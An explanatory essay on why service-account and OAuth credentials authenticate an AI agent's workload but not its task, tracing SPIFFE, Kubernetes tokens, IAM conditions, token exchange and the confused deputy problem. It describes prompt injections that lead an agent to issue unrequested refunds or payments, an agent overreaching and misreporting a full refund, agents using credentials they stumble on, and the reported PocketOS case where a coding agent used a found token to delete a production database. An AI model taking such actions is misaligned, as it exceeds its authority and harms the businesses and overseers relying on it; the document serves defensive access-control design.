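# Why service accounts authenticate a workload but not the task it is performing

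## What a service account proves

A service account is an account that belongs to software rather than to a person. A program that calls another program without a person there to log in needs its own way to identify itself. Its operators therefore give it an account with permissions and arrange for it to receive a credential, usually a signed token or a certificate, which it presents with each call. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 of them for every human identity.

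A service that receives a call needs *authentication* to establish who is calling and *authorization* to decide what that caller may do. Engineers keep the two separate, sometimes in different products. AWS's *How IAM works*, a guide to the permission system of Amazon's cloud, describes one step that matches the credentials to a known caller and a later step that finds the policies for that caller and grants or refuses the request. SPIFFE, an open standard for giving software verifiable names, covers only authentication. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) lists authorization among the project's non-goals.

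Neither step covers the *task*, meaning the assignment that the call serves. This hardly matters with ordinary software, which does the job its developers wrote it to do. It matters more with an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses each next step. Suppose a shop uses such an agent for customer support, and the agent's service account may create refunds. An employee tells the agent to refund 40 euros on order 1182, and the agent calls the shop's payment service. Following the agent's credential from the beginning shows how much the payment service can verify about that call.

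### How the platform identifies a process

A *workload* is a running piece of software, such as a container or a function, that calls other services. A new workload needs a credential to prove its identity, but the issuer must know its identity before providing one. Putting a password in a configuration file doesn't solve this, because anyone who can read the file can copy the password. SPIFFE instead uses *attestation*, in which the platform inspects the process to determine what it is.

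SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how SPIRE, software that implements the standard, does this in two rounds. SPIRE has a central server and a helper program on every machine. (The documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it isn't an AI agent.) In the first round, the helper proves which machine it is running on. On Amazon's cloud, it typically sends the server an identity document that Amazon issued for that machine, and the server checks the document with Amazon. The server then gives the helper its own identity and the entries for the workloads it may vouch for.

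The other round, which SPIFFE's documentation sums up as the question "Who is this process?", begins when a workload requests its identity from the helper. The workload sends no password and needs no record of its own name. The helper queries the operating system's kernel to identify the calling process, then collects facts about that process from the kernel and from other software on the same machine. It compares these facts with entries that an operator had registered and, if they match, gives the workload the corresponding identity document.

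Vega gives a worked example. A service may receive the name `spiffe://acme.com/billing/payments` if it meets four conditions:

- it runs on an Amazon machine in a particular security group;
- it runs in the "payments" section of the cluster;
- it runs under the service account "pay-svc";
- its container started from an image with a particular ID.

This is good evidence of the workload's identity, because an impostor would have to get the right image running under the right account on the right machine, which is much harder than copying a password. But all four conditions describe where the software runs and how it got there, so they hold equally for every job the process does.

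Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, has a built-in mechanism, described in *Managing Service Accounts*. Containers run inside a *pod*, the unit that Kubernetes starts and stops, and every pod runs under a service account. A program on each machine, the kubelet, requests a token for the pod from the cluster's central API server and saves it in a file that the containers can read. *KEP-1205*, a Kubernetes design proposal for these tokens, has the kubelet use its own credentials to request tokens for the pods on its machine, and requires it to tie each token to a pod. By default a token lasts one hour. The kubelet replaces each token before it expires, and deleting the pod invalidates its tokens early. Older versions of Kubernetes relied on tokens that never expired. An operator can still create one by hand, though the documentation recommends the short-lived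 kind.

### Inside the token

The token is a JSON Web Token, a short piece of structured text with a digital signature. Its fields go by the name of *claims*. Here is the example from the Kubernetes documentation, in a different order and without the "https" prefixes and the unique IDs of the node, pod and account:

```
{
  "iss": "my-cluster.example.com",
  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:my-namespace:my-serviceaccount",
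  "aud": ["my-audience.example.com"],
  "iat": 1729601640,
  "nbf": 1729601640,
  "exp": 1729605240,
  "jti": "aed34954-b33a-4142-b1ec-389d6bbb4936",
  "kubernetes.io": {
    "namespace": "my-namespace",
    "node": { "name": "my-node" },
    "pod": { "name": "my-pod" },
    "serviceaccount": { "name": "my-serviceaccount" }
  }
}
```

The issuer, `iss`, is the cluster that signed the token, and the receiving service uses it to choose the public key for checking the signature. The subject, `sub`, identifies the caller by its service account. The audience, `aud`, is the service the token is meant for. A service should refuse a token issued for a different audience, so that a token stolen at one service can't be used at another.

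The next fields are times, in seconds since the start of 1970. `iat` is when the cluster issued the token, `nbf` ("not before") is when it becomes valid, and `exp` is when it expires. This token was valid for 3,600 seconds, the default hour, from 12:54 to 13:54 UTC on 22 October 2024.

The `jti` claim is the token's serial number. *KEP-4193*, the Kubernetes design proposal that added it, explains that the cluster can write this number into its audit log each time someone uses the token. It also added the node (the machine) to the token, so that an outside service could notice if a thief presented the token from a different machine. The pod claim ties the token to one running copy of the software. In its full form, the claim includes a unique ID as well as a name, so a new pod that reuses the old name does not match.

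The payment service can check all this in two ways. It can verify the signature, issuer, audience and times itself. This is quick, but the Kubernetes documentation warns that a token whose pod has disappeared still passes until it expires. Alternatively, the service can send the token to the cluster for review. The cluster looks up whether the pod and the account still exist and returns the account's name, its groups, and the names of the pod and the machine. However, for a token tied to a pod, the cluster copies the machine's name into the token and doesn't check it again later.

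A token of this kind is a *bearer token*, which works for whoever holds it. This weakness remains whichever way the service checks the token, so SPIFFE advises workloads to use certificates where they can. A workload with a certificate also holds a private key, which it uses to prove that the certificate is its own and never sends to anyone.

For the support agent, the payment service can establish that the call carries a valid token for the agent's service account, that the cluster issued the token within the last hour, and that the token belongs to a certain pod. Workload identity, as Otsuka and colleagues put it, authenticates "the container and not the content". The token contains nothing about order 1182, and it hardly could, because the kubelet fetched it on its own schedule, quite possibly before the employee had typed anything, and the agent may work through dozens of tasks before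 the hour is up.

People found it good enough to authenticate only the workload partly because each workload was expected to have a narrow purpose. SPIFFE defines a workload as a piece of software deployed "for a single purpose", and Kubernetes users are likewise expected to create service accounts "for specific tasks". If a program only sends invoices, you know more or less why it is calling once you know which program it is. Its identity is an imperfect stand-in for its purpose, since programs have bugs and attackers break into them, but developers can at least read the code and see what it will do.

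An agent weakens that link. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) points out that a service account is static while an agent's current goal, model and skills change as it runs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) notes that a reviewer has no fixed code to approve, because an agent's behaviour depends on a model, a prompt and every piece of text it reads during a task. The support agent might handle a refund, a change of address and a complaint about a late parcel within five minutes, all under the same service account.

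An operator could, in principle, create a separate service account for every refund. The subject claim would then name something close to a task. Someone would still have to write the permissions for each account and make sure that the agent used it only for that refund.

### What the permission check compares

So much for who is calling. The payment service now has to decide whether to allow the call, and here the large cloud providers offer a good model of how such checks work. AWS's *Processing the request context* breaks the check into four parts:

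- the *principal*, which is AWS's word for the caller;
- the *action*, such as creating a storage bucket;
- the *resource* on which the caller wants to act;
- the *conditions*, any further tests that the request must pass.

AWS gathers the facts about a request into one record and compares it with the policies that administrators have written. In the guide's example, a policy lets a caller create one named bucket if the caller has a tag for department 123. AWS allows a caller with that tag to create the bucket. A request to delete the bucket doesn't match the policy because the action is different, and neither does a request from a caller with a tag for department 321 or no tag. AWS refuses any request that no policy allows, and a policy that explicitly forbids a request overrides any that allow it.

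The principal, action and resource don't include a reason for the request. Conditions are more promising, because they can test many things. AWS lists the condition keys that work across its services in five groups: properties of the caller, the caller's session, the network, the resource and the request. An administrator can use these keys to require that a request arrive before a certain date, from a certain network address, over an encrypted connection, or from someone who has logged in with a second factor. Google Cloud's *Overview of IAM Conditions* describes similar conditions, based on the resource or on details of the request, and its *Attribute reference for IAM Conditions* includes access on a schedule or for a limited time.

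None of the cross-service condition keys on the AWS list specifies a purpose, but three come close.

Tags come closest to identifying the task. The sample request in the AWS guide has the tag "project=blue", and an administrator can attach tags to an account or to a single session. A shop could open a session for its agent with the tag "task=refund-1182" and write a policy that requires that tag. AWS would then check that the two pieces of text match. A match shows only that whoever opened the session gave it that tag, not that a given call within the session has anything to do with order 1182.

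Another candidate is the "referer" key, which hints at why a request came in by giving the address of the web page where a user clicked a link. But the caller supplies the value, and AWS warns that unauthorized parties can set it to whatever they like. Any purpose field that the caller fills in would have the same weakness, because a misdirected agent could write "customer refund" in it as easily as a well-behaved one.

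The keys most relevant to agents concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to reach outside tools. A policy can use them to test whether a request came through one of AWS's own MCP servers, and the AWS example uses this test to block the deletion of buckets and database tables. Google Cloud's *CEL attributes for IAM Unified Access Policies* describes similar attributes, which let a policy test whether a registered destination is an agent, an MCP server or a skill. Such rules help an administrator treat agents more strictly than people, but they identify the channel a request came through, which is the same for every task the agent performs.

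Individual services add their own keys, and some checks can examine the contents of a request. AWS's guide mentions conditions that apply when a specific value appears in a call. Podala Narasimha gives an example from Kubernetes, where ordinary role permissions cover verbs and resources, such as "update" and "deployments". These permissions can allow an agent to change how many copies of a program are running, but they can't also forbid it to set the number to zero, which would switch the program off. A separate Kubernetes mechanism can forbid this because it examines the content of each change before accepting it. A permission check can therefore cover the arguments of a call, provided somebody has thought of the rule and written it down in advance.

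### OAuth tokens and scopes

A service account represents the agent itself. OAuth is the usual standard for software that acts for a particular person, and later proposals extend it for agents. If the employee has an account with the payment service and wants the agent to use it, the agent sends the employee to an *authorization server*, which handles logins and consent. The employee logs in, sees a list of *scopes*, which are named permissions such as "create refunds", and approves them. The authorization server then issues the agent an *access token* that carries those scopes or points to a record of them. The agent attaches the token to its calls, and the payment service checks that the token is genuine and current and that its scopes cover the action. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who obtains one can use it.

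*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, separates two jobs that arise when an agent acts for a user. The service has to authenticate the agent's software, often through a workload identity, and someone has to authenticate the user and record which permissions the user means to delegate. An OAuth token can therefore link a call to a person who agreed to delegate some permissions, which the Kubernetes token above cannot do. A draft framework at the IETF, a body that sets internet standards, combines existing standards of this kind for agents.

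The person has still agreed only to a kind of action. In South's account, the service has to decide whether this agent may perform this action, on behalf of this person or organization, at this time. The task is not one of those four facts. Timing is also a problem, because the "create refunds" scope was registered before order 1182 had a problem. Steinder and Franke note that developers register OAuth scopes when they set up an application, whereas an agent finds out which services it needs while it is working.

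### Two refunds with the same credential

Now suppose that a few minutes after the 40-euro refund the agent sends another call, for 400 euros on a different order. Nobody asked for it. Side by side, the two calls look like this to the payment service:

| | The refund the employee asked for | The refund nobody asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the token | The support agent's service account | The support agent's service account |
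| Audience | The payment service | The payment service |
| Pod | The agent's pod | The agent's pod |
| Token expired? | No | No |
| Action | Create a refund | Create a refund |
| Time and network conditions | Met | Met |
| Order | 1182 | A different order |
| Amount | 40 euros | 400 euros |
| Decision | Allow | Allow |

The two requests differ only in their arguments. They carry the same credential, with the same serial number, and the permission check compares the same things and gets the same result. Replacing the service account token with an OAuth token that has the scope "create refunds" would not change the bottom row. An investigator reading the audit log the next day would find two entries under one token, with nothing wrong in either.

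If the payment service refused any refund over 100 euros from the agent, it would stop the 400-euro call, but only because the amount is large. A shop should probably have such a limit, but a 40-euro refund on the wrong order would still go through. The limit would also block an identical 400-euro call on a day when an employee had told the agent to refund 400 euros on that order.

The 400-euro refund is wrong because it doesn't match what the employee asked for. The payment service can't detect the mismatch from the call, because the employee sent the request to the agent in a chat message that the service never received. The service would allow the call whether the agent had misread an order number or had become a *confused deputy*, a program that someone has led into using its legitimate authority for their own ends.

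All of this also assumes that the shop gave its agent a service account. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as callers with their own identity, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings that several programs use. If the shop used a shared key, the payment service couldn't even establish that the support agent had made the call.

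## How a valid credential comes to serve the wrong task

Suppose a company's invoicing program runs under a service account that can also delete customer records, perhaps because somebody copied the permissions from another program. This is careless, but the code in ordinary software usually limits the harm a broad permission can do. The invoicing program has no code that deletes customer records, so the permission goes unused unless an attacker breaks in.

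An AI agent has no such code to limit it. It can make any call that its tools and credential allow, including calls nobody had in mind when they set up the account.

Ordinary programs have also misused valid permissions when their input led them to. The best-known case is almost fifty years old, and the remedy it prompted still shapes proposals for agents.

### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called "a nearly true story" from around 1977 about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and customers started it by typing `RUN (SYSX)FORT`. They could also name a file to receive debugging output, and the compiler would open that file and write to it.

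Tymshare also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its staff had the compiler record statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT. The compiler needed its own permission to write there, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to any file in its own directory.

The same directory held (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing records. A customer learned that name and entered it as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

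Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found something wrong with each:

- The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere.
- It could refuse any name in SYSX, but that directory name didn't exist when programmers wrote the output code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there.
- It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

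The compiler's output code was correct when the programmers wrote it. Hardy argued that it became wrong on the day Tymshare gave the compiler its licence. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources and couldn't tell the operating system which one it was using. The customer lent it the right to write to the customer's files, which it needed for the debugging output, and Tymshare gave it the right to write in SYSX, which it needed for the statistics. The operating system only checked whether the compiler had some right to open the file, which it did.

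Tymshare then added a command that let a program "switch hats". The compiler could now ask to open a file on the customer's authority alone, so a request for (SYSX)BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and the command didn't cover permissions for things other than files. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

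### Ambient authority and capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term *ambient authority* for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to go through. Someone there who is both a visitor and the caretaker can't ask to enter only as a visitor.

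The support agent presents a token when it calls the payment service, so its authority isn't ambient in the strictest sense. But it presents the same token with every call, and the token covers every refund. This puts the agent in much the same position as the compiler. The agent can't tell the payment service that it means to use only the authority it received for order 1182.

Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a specific object and grants the right to use it. A file name only identifies a file, and anyone can type it. A program gets a capability only by creating the object or by receiving the capability from someone who already has it.

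In a capability system, Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would have passed the compiler a capability for their own file instead of typing a name. The compiler would have used the first capability to write the statistics and the second to write the debugging output, without checking any names. A customer who knew the billing file's name still could not have directed output to it, because they would have had no capability for it to pass. Unix file descriptors are similar. A file descriptor is a number that stands for a file a program has already opened, and the program can pass it to another program.

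In the shop, the employee would give the agent the right to refund order 1182 along with the request. An order number in a customer's email would not give it the right to refund that order. The shop would also have to remove the agent's general permission to create refunds, since the agent could otherwise create refunds without using the capability. Hardy had already seen a similar problem in some systems that added capabilities to their existing mechanisms. He wrote that they sometimes suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained.

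### What a capability doesn't cover

A deputy that uses capabilities can still be confused. Miller and colleagues point out that a person with a ring of keys can try each one until the door opens. To be safe, a program has to remember what each capability is for and use it only for that. A compiler can do this because its programmers write separate code for the statistics and the debugging output. An agent with capabilities for ten different refunds would have to keep them apart by its own judgement, which is what the shop was worried about.

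Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), proved that there is a limit even for carefully written programs. They designed a small programming language in which an attacker's code runs before or after a trusted deputy's code, and they defined when the deputy is safe. For every memory location that the attacker wants to change, at least one of these conditions must hold:

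- the location ends up with the same value whatever the attacker does;
- the attacker could have written the final value there directly.

An attacker who can't affect the value has achieved nothing, and an attacker who could have written it directly doesn't need a deputy.

Capabilities pass this test in a simplified version of Hardy's case, but fail it for a deputy whose single line of code copies a value from a location the attacker can change to one the attacker can't. If the attacker writes 42 to the first location, the deputy copies it to the second. The attacker never names the protected location, and the deputy uses its own capability on the location its programmer intended. Rajani and colleagues call this a value attack.

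Suppose an agent has a capability for refunds on order 1182 but chooses the amount itself. A customer could change the amount by writing that the shop has agreed to 400 euros, without mentioning any other order.

Fixing the amount at 40 euros would prevent that, but another of their examples would still apply. The attacker controls only a yes-or-no value, which determines which of two fixed numbers the deputy writes. If the employee had told the agent to refund the 40 euros only if the parcel arrived damaged, a dishonest email could still trigger a wrong refund, even with an exact capability.

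Rajani and colleagues also proved that capabilities stop every such attack if the deputy never holds a capability for anything the attacker wants to change. For example, nobody can trick an agent into making a refund if it can't make refunds. The researchers concede that this condition rules out almost every useful program.

Their alternative is to track where each value came from and stop the deputy from writing attacker-influenced values to protected locations. When the tracking includes influence through yes-or-no decisions, it prevents all these attacks in their language. But they had to allow exceptions for influence the programmer wants, such as the effect of a customer's program size on that customer's bill. A complaint should likewise affect a refund, but proper influence is hard to separate from improper influence when a language model reads the complaint and the employee's instruction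 together as text.

### Four ways to misuse valid authority

Several recent papers apply Hardy's idea to agents. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one in which an agent uses its own right to a resource to access it for the user who started the task, who has no such right. In its example, a user asks to see all employee salaries, and an agent with administrative access to the personnel database looks them up.

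That definition requires a user who asks for something they aren't entitled to. The employee in the refund example is entitled to everything they asked for, and the agent can still go wrong. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the confused deputy in words that also fit this wider problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." An agent can use its authorization in unintended ways because of injected text, a misreading, overreach, or a credential it happens to find.

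In a *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in text that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. For example, a customer might end a complaint about order 1182 with a line claiming that the finance department has also approved a 400-euro refund on order 2207. The agent has to read the complaint to do its job. If it treats that line as an instruction, it sends the payment service a valid call for a refund nobody approved.

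The customer is then in the Tymshare user's position, but with more options. The Tymshare user could supply only a file name, and the compiler would treat a given name the same way each time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's decision is probabilistic and depends on its prompt, and that the attacker's request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's response instead of as an explicit command. Authority also passes through several people and programs.

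In that paper's worked example, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a side effect, such as a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the job was only to read. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one reason this works is that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

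An agent can misread the task without any attacker being involved. If the customer has two orders, 1182 and 1128, the agent may refund the right amount, 40 euros, to the right customer but on order 1128 instead of 1182. A capability limited to one order would prevent this mistake if the employee chose the order when handing over the capability, but not if the agent read the message first and then requested a capability for the order it thought the employee meant.

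An agent **overreaches** when it understands the task but goes too far to finish it. Suppose it has to issue a partial refund on a 400-euro order, and the payment service rejects partial refunds on that order because of a discount. A person would probably go back and ask. The agent might instead refund the full 400 euros and report that the customer has their money, and its service account would permit every step.

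**Credentials the agent happens to find.** Now suppose the shop has suspended the agent's permission to create refunds. The agent searches a shared folder, finds the finance team's API key in an old script, and uses it to refund 40 euros on order 1182. The employee wanted exactly this refund, but the agent had no authority to make it, and the audit log will attribute it to the finance team. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) summarizes the rule for such credentials as "Possession implies usability". Under this rule, the use doesn't have to follow from the request that gave rise to the authority.

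Narrowing the agent's own credential doesn't help in this last case, and it may even give the agent more refusals to work around.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted its production database, which held its customers' live data, on 24 April 2026. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, published Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026).

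The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway. It searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the job, and sent Railway a request to delete the volume, which held the production database. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

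The agent overreached without any attacker being involved. It used a credential it had found by chance, and it had probably misread its surroundings too. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is consistent with the other events, but it is weak evidence because a model composes such an explanation afterward and may not be able to report why it acted.

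Crane had created the token only to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services. He says nothing warned him that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab confirms that the token had access to the whole account, the broadest access Railway offers. Railway's API handled the request as it would one from a deployment script. Such scripts had relied on the same arrangement for years, but somebody had written down in advance what each one would do. Abdelwahab writes that an agent works from "an interpretation of a task, and that interpretation can drift".

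The two accounts differ on whether a narrower token was available. Crane says that Railway's customers can't limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that the right scope existed but that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* documentation suggests that each is partly right. It lists three types of API token, which differ in how much of an account they can access, but none is limited to a kind of operation, such as managing domains.

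| Credential | What it reaches | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token (the one the agent found) | Everything in the account | No |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Not if the database was in that workspace |
| Project token for production | The production environment of one project | Probably not |
| Project token for staging | The staging environment of one project | Yes, since the volume was in production |
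| Token for managing domains only | Custom domains | Yes, but it isn't among Railway's three types |

Railway advises AI agents to use the narrowest token that does the job. For the agent's task, that would have been a staging token. But the token in the file was there to manage domains. Those domains probably belonged to production services, in which case the narrowest token that could manage them was a project token for production, which could probably have deleted the database as well. PocketOS needed a token limited to certain operations, but Railway only let it limit where a token could be used. Abdelwahab's remark that the right scope existed therefore seems too generous to Railway.

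Railway eventually recovered the data, after PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. Railway also changed its API to delay deletions by 48 hours, as its website already did. The delay protects against mistaken deletions regardless of which token the caller holds.

A domains-only token would have saved the database, but it wouldn't have limited the agent to its task. If the agent had decided to fix the mismatch by removing one of PocketOS's web addresses, the token would have been valid for that, and Railway would have removed the address.

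## First view: an agent is a workload, and existing standards suffice

Security engineers advised against credentials like the token in PocketOS's files long before AI agents existed, and some of them think securing agents is mostly a matter of finally following that advice.

The main text for this view is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that goes to the IETF for discussion and may still change. It defines an agent as a workload that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools until it reaches a stopping point. An agent therefore needs what other workloads need: an identifier, credentials, a way to authenticate and a way to obtain authorization. Standards for all four already exist, and the draft combines them into what it calls an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). Its six authors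 work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity, adopted the July 2026 text as a starting point and is developing it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo traces the group's decision to write it to an IETF meeting in Montreal, where every new proposal for agent identity seemed to start from scratch and reinvent token formats that already worked. He concluded that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." He grants that agents are riskier than ordinary services because they choose their tools while running, cross between organizations' systems, and may live for only seconds. But he sees these risks as reasons to use the existing standards properly, since each is already used in production somewhere.

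### The design, applied to the support agent

Suppose the shop rebuilds its support agent according to the July draft. The agent gets exactly one identifier, such as `spiffe://shop.example/support-agent`, which stays the same for as long as that workload identity exists. Access decisions and audit records all refer to it. The identifier leaves out the task on purpose, which makes sense because an auditor who wants to know what the agent did last month can search for one name instead of four thousand.

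The agent also gets a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The credential must have an expiry time and should be short-lived. Before issuing or renewing it, the platform can check the agent's software and environment, much as SPIRE does. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" because they prove nothing about the caller and tend to stay valid for a long time.

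The agent can sign each request if it has its own key. In one of the draft's methods, the signature covers the kind of request, its address and a digest of its contents. The payment service can then tell that the agent sent this exact message, "refund 40 euros on order 1182", and that nobody altered it on the way, which a plain Kubernetes token can't show. But if the agent misreads the order number and requests a refund on order 1128, the signature will still be valid.

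Another rule keeps all credentials away from the language model. This is possible because an agent consists of a model that produces text and an ordinary program that carries out the calls specified in that text. The program holds the credential and attaches it to the call, so the model cannot reveal the credential even if a customer's email contains an instruction to print it.

These rules would probably have saved PocketOS's database. Under them, nobody would have left a static token where a coding agent could read it, and Railway would have required the caller to prove possession of a key, though the agent could have used the private key too if it had been in the same file. But keeping the credential from the model only prevents the model from leaking it. The model can still request a 400-euro refund through the surrounding program, which will attach the credential as usual.

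The draft relies on OAuth for authorization. When the agent acts for an employee, the access token names the agent in the `client_id` field and the employee in `sub`. The payment service must take both into account, and the agent should request only the permissions the task needs. The draft adds rules for cases where a user must confirm an action.

Finally, the shop must keep a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. For every decision, the log must record the agent, the person it acted for, the resource, the action, the time and a number that links related events. It doesn't have to record the task, but an investigator who finds the 400-euro refund could now see which employee the agent was acting for and ask them about it. Services can also warn one another, while the agent is still working, that they have withdrawn its access or now consider it a higher risk.

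### Token exchange and the "act" claim

The agent may need to exchange one token for another before it can call the payment service. The IETF published a standard for this, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), in 2020. Kasselman and colleagues use it in several places, such as when a tool has to call another service and shouldn't pass on the token it received.

The exchange for the refund could go like this:

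1. The employee logs in to the support application, which receives a token for the employee and passes it to the agent.
2. The agent sends the authorization server the employee's token as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token". It also names the service it wants to call and the scope it wants.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this employee.
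4. It issues a new token for the payment service.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.shop.example",
  "sub": "employee-17",
  "scope": "create_refunds",
  "exp": 1796478840,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/support-agent"
  }
}
```

The `act` claim, short for "actor", identifies the party using the authority, while `sub` identifies the person whose authority it is. Without `act`, the token could look as if the employee had made the call in person. RFC 8693 calls that impersonation, and uses the term delegation when the token identifies both parties. If the support agent hands the work to a second agent, the server can nest one `act` claim inside another, with the current actor outermost.

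The AIMS draft puts the agent's name in `client_id` instead, which is enough when one agent acts for one user. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory proposal for platforms that host many agents, suggests `act` as one way to add users to its design later.

RFC 8693 also defines a `may_act` claim, which specifies in advance who may act for a token's subject. This claim, too, identifies a party but not a purpose. The token above can therefore be used for either the 40-euro refund or the 400-euro refund. It is better than a bare service account token because it shows that the agent is working for employee 17, but that employee may ask for forty refunds in a day, and the token doesn't show which one the agent is handling.

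### How far current tools narrow the permission

Holders of this view can answer that the standards let the shop narrow what the token allows, as well as name the parties. Several products already narrow tokens this way.

The simplest measure is to give every agent its own account. A shop with one agent for refunds and another for changes of address can then prevent the second from moving money. But according to Carleton, an engineer at Anthropic who was not writing for the company, the person who creates an agent usually has no right to set up credentials at the services it will call, so in practice all the agents in an installation share one credential. His proposal would let the platform vouch for each new agent with a signed statement, so that an administrator has to approve the platform only once. The statement can include the agent's roles and the chat channel it works in. A channel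 identifies the task more narrowly than a service account does, but agents handle many refunds in the same support channel.

AWS can narrow the permissions for each session. A program that opens a temporary session can attach a *session policy*, and the session then has only the permissions that both the underlying role and the session policy allow. Suppose the shop stored its refunds by order number in DynamoDB, an Amazon database, and paid out whatever amount the agent entered there. A session policy could restrict the agent to the records for order 1182. A call for order 2207 would then fail, even if a customer's email had persuaded the agent to make it. However, the policy can't limit the amount the agent writes into the record, and the session lasts at least fifteen minutes, long enough for an agent to take many actions.

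Google Cloud offers something similar for stored files. A trusted program exchanges a broad token, which the agent never holds, for a *downscoped* one that works only for certain storage locations and kinds of access. If the agent has to look at photographs of the damaged parcel, the program can give it a token that lets it read only files whose names begin with "orders/1182/".

GitLab, a platform where developers store and review code, has a feature called *composite identity* that links an agent's service account to the person who started the job. GitLab then allows a request only if both have access. This handles the salary example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, because the database would refuse a user without access even when the agent has it. In the shop example, though, both the employee and the agent are allowed to create refunds, so the check would pass for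 either amount.

OAuth permissions can be more specific than a scope like "create refunds". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the agent request a permission that could specify an order number and an amount, if the payment service supports those fields.

Here is how the two wrong refunds would fare, assuming that the employee's request was for 40 euros on order 1182 and that somebody had set the limits correctly:

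| What the shop uses | 400 euros on a different order | 400 euros on order 1182 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account for the agent | Allow | Allow |
| A token that names the agent and the employee | Allow | Allow |
| A composite identity | Allow | Allow |
| A session limited to order 1182 | Refuse | Allow |
| A detailed permission for 40 euros on order 1182 | Refuse | Refuse |

These standards and products do respectably, given that most of them weren't designed with language models in mind. But every "refuse" in the table depends on someone having put the right order number into the session or the permission before the agent made its call. If the employee clicks a refund button on the page for order 1182, the shop's software can fill in the number. If the employee types a message in a chat, something has to read the message to find the number. If the agent reads it and then requests its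 own permission, a misread order number goes straight into the token.

### What NIST said in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began the year with much the same view as the AIMS group. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, builds example systems with commercial products and publishes guides to them. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies. It listed OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP among the candidate standards and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

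The paper also asked the public several questions, some of which concern the gap between a workload and its task. It asked whether the data that describe an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task, how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and "How might an agent convey the intent of its actions?" The last question suggests that the paper does not assume OAuth or SPIFFE already provides a way to convey intent.

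The centre received more than 600 responses. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, drew on them to argue that companies were repeating old mistakes with agents by sharing credentials, relying on static keys and granting access that was far too broad. Its case is very close to Lombardo's. The post names SPIFFE and OAuth as mechanisms for identifying and authorizing agents in companies, and describes established standards as the foundation for future protocols.

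Fisher and Galluzzo were more cautious about permissions. They wrote that moving to modern protocols "doesn't automatically solve the problem" of broad access, which security teams have struggled with for decades. Agents are likely to make it worse, because they work from general instructions and may try several ways to reach a goal. Fisher and Galluzzo warned that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may look for abandoned credentials to get around the limits, which is roughly what happened at PocketOS. For finer control, they pointed to Rich Authorization Requests and newer work such as transaction tokens.

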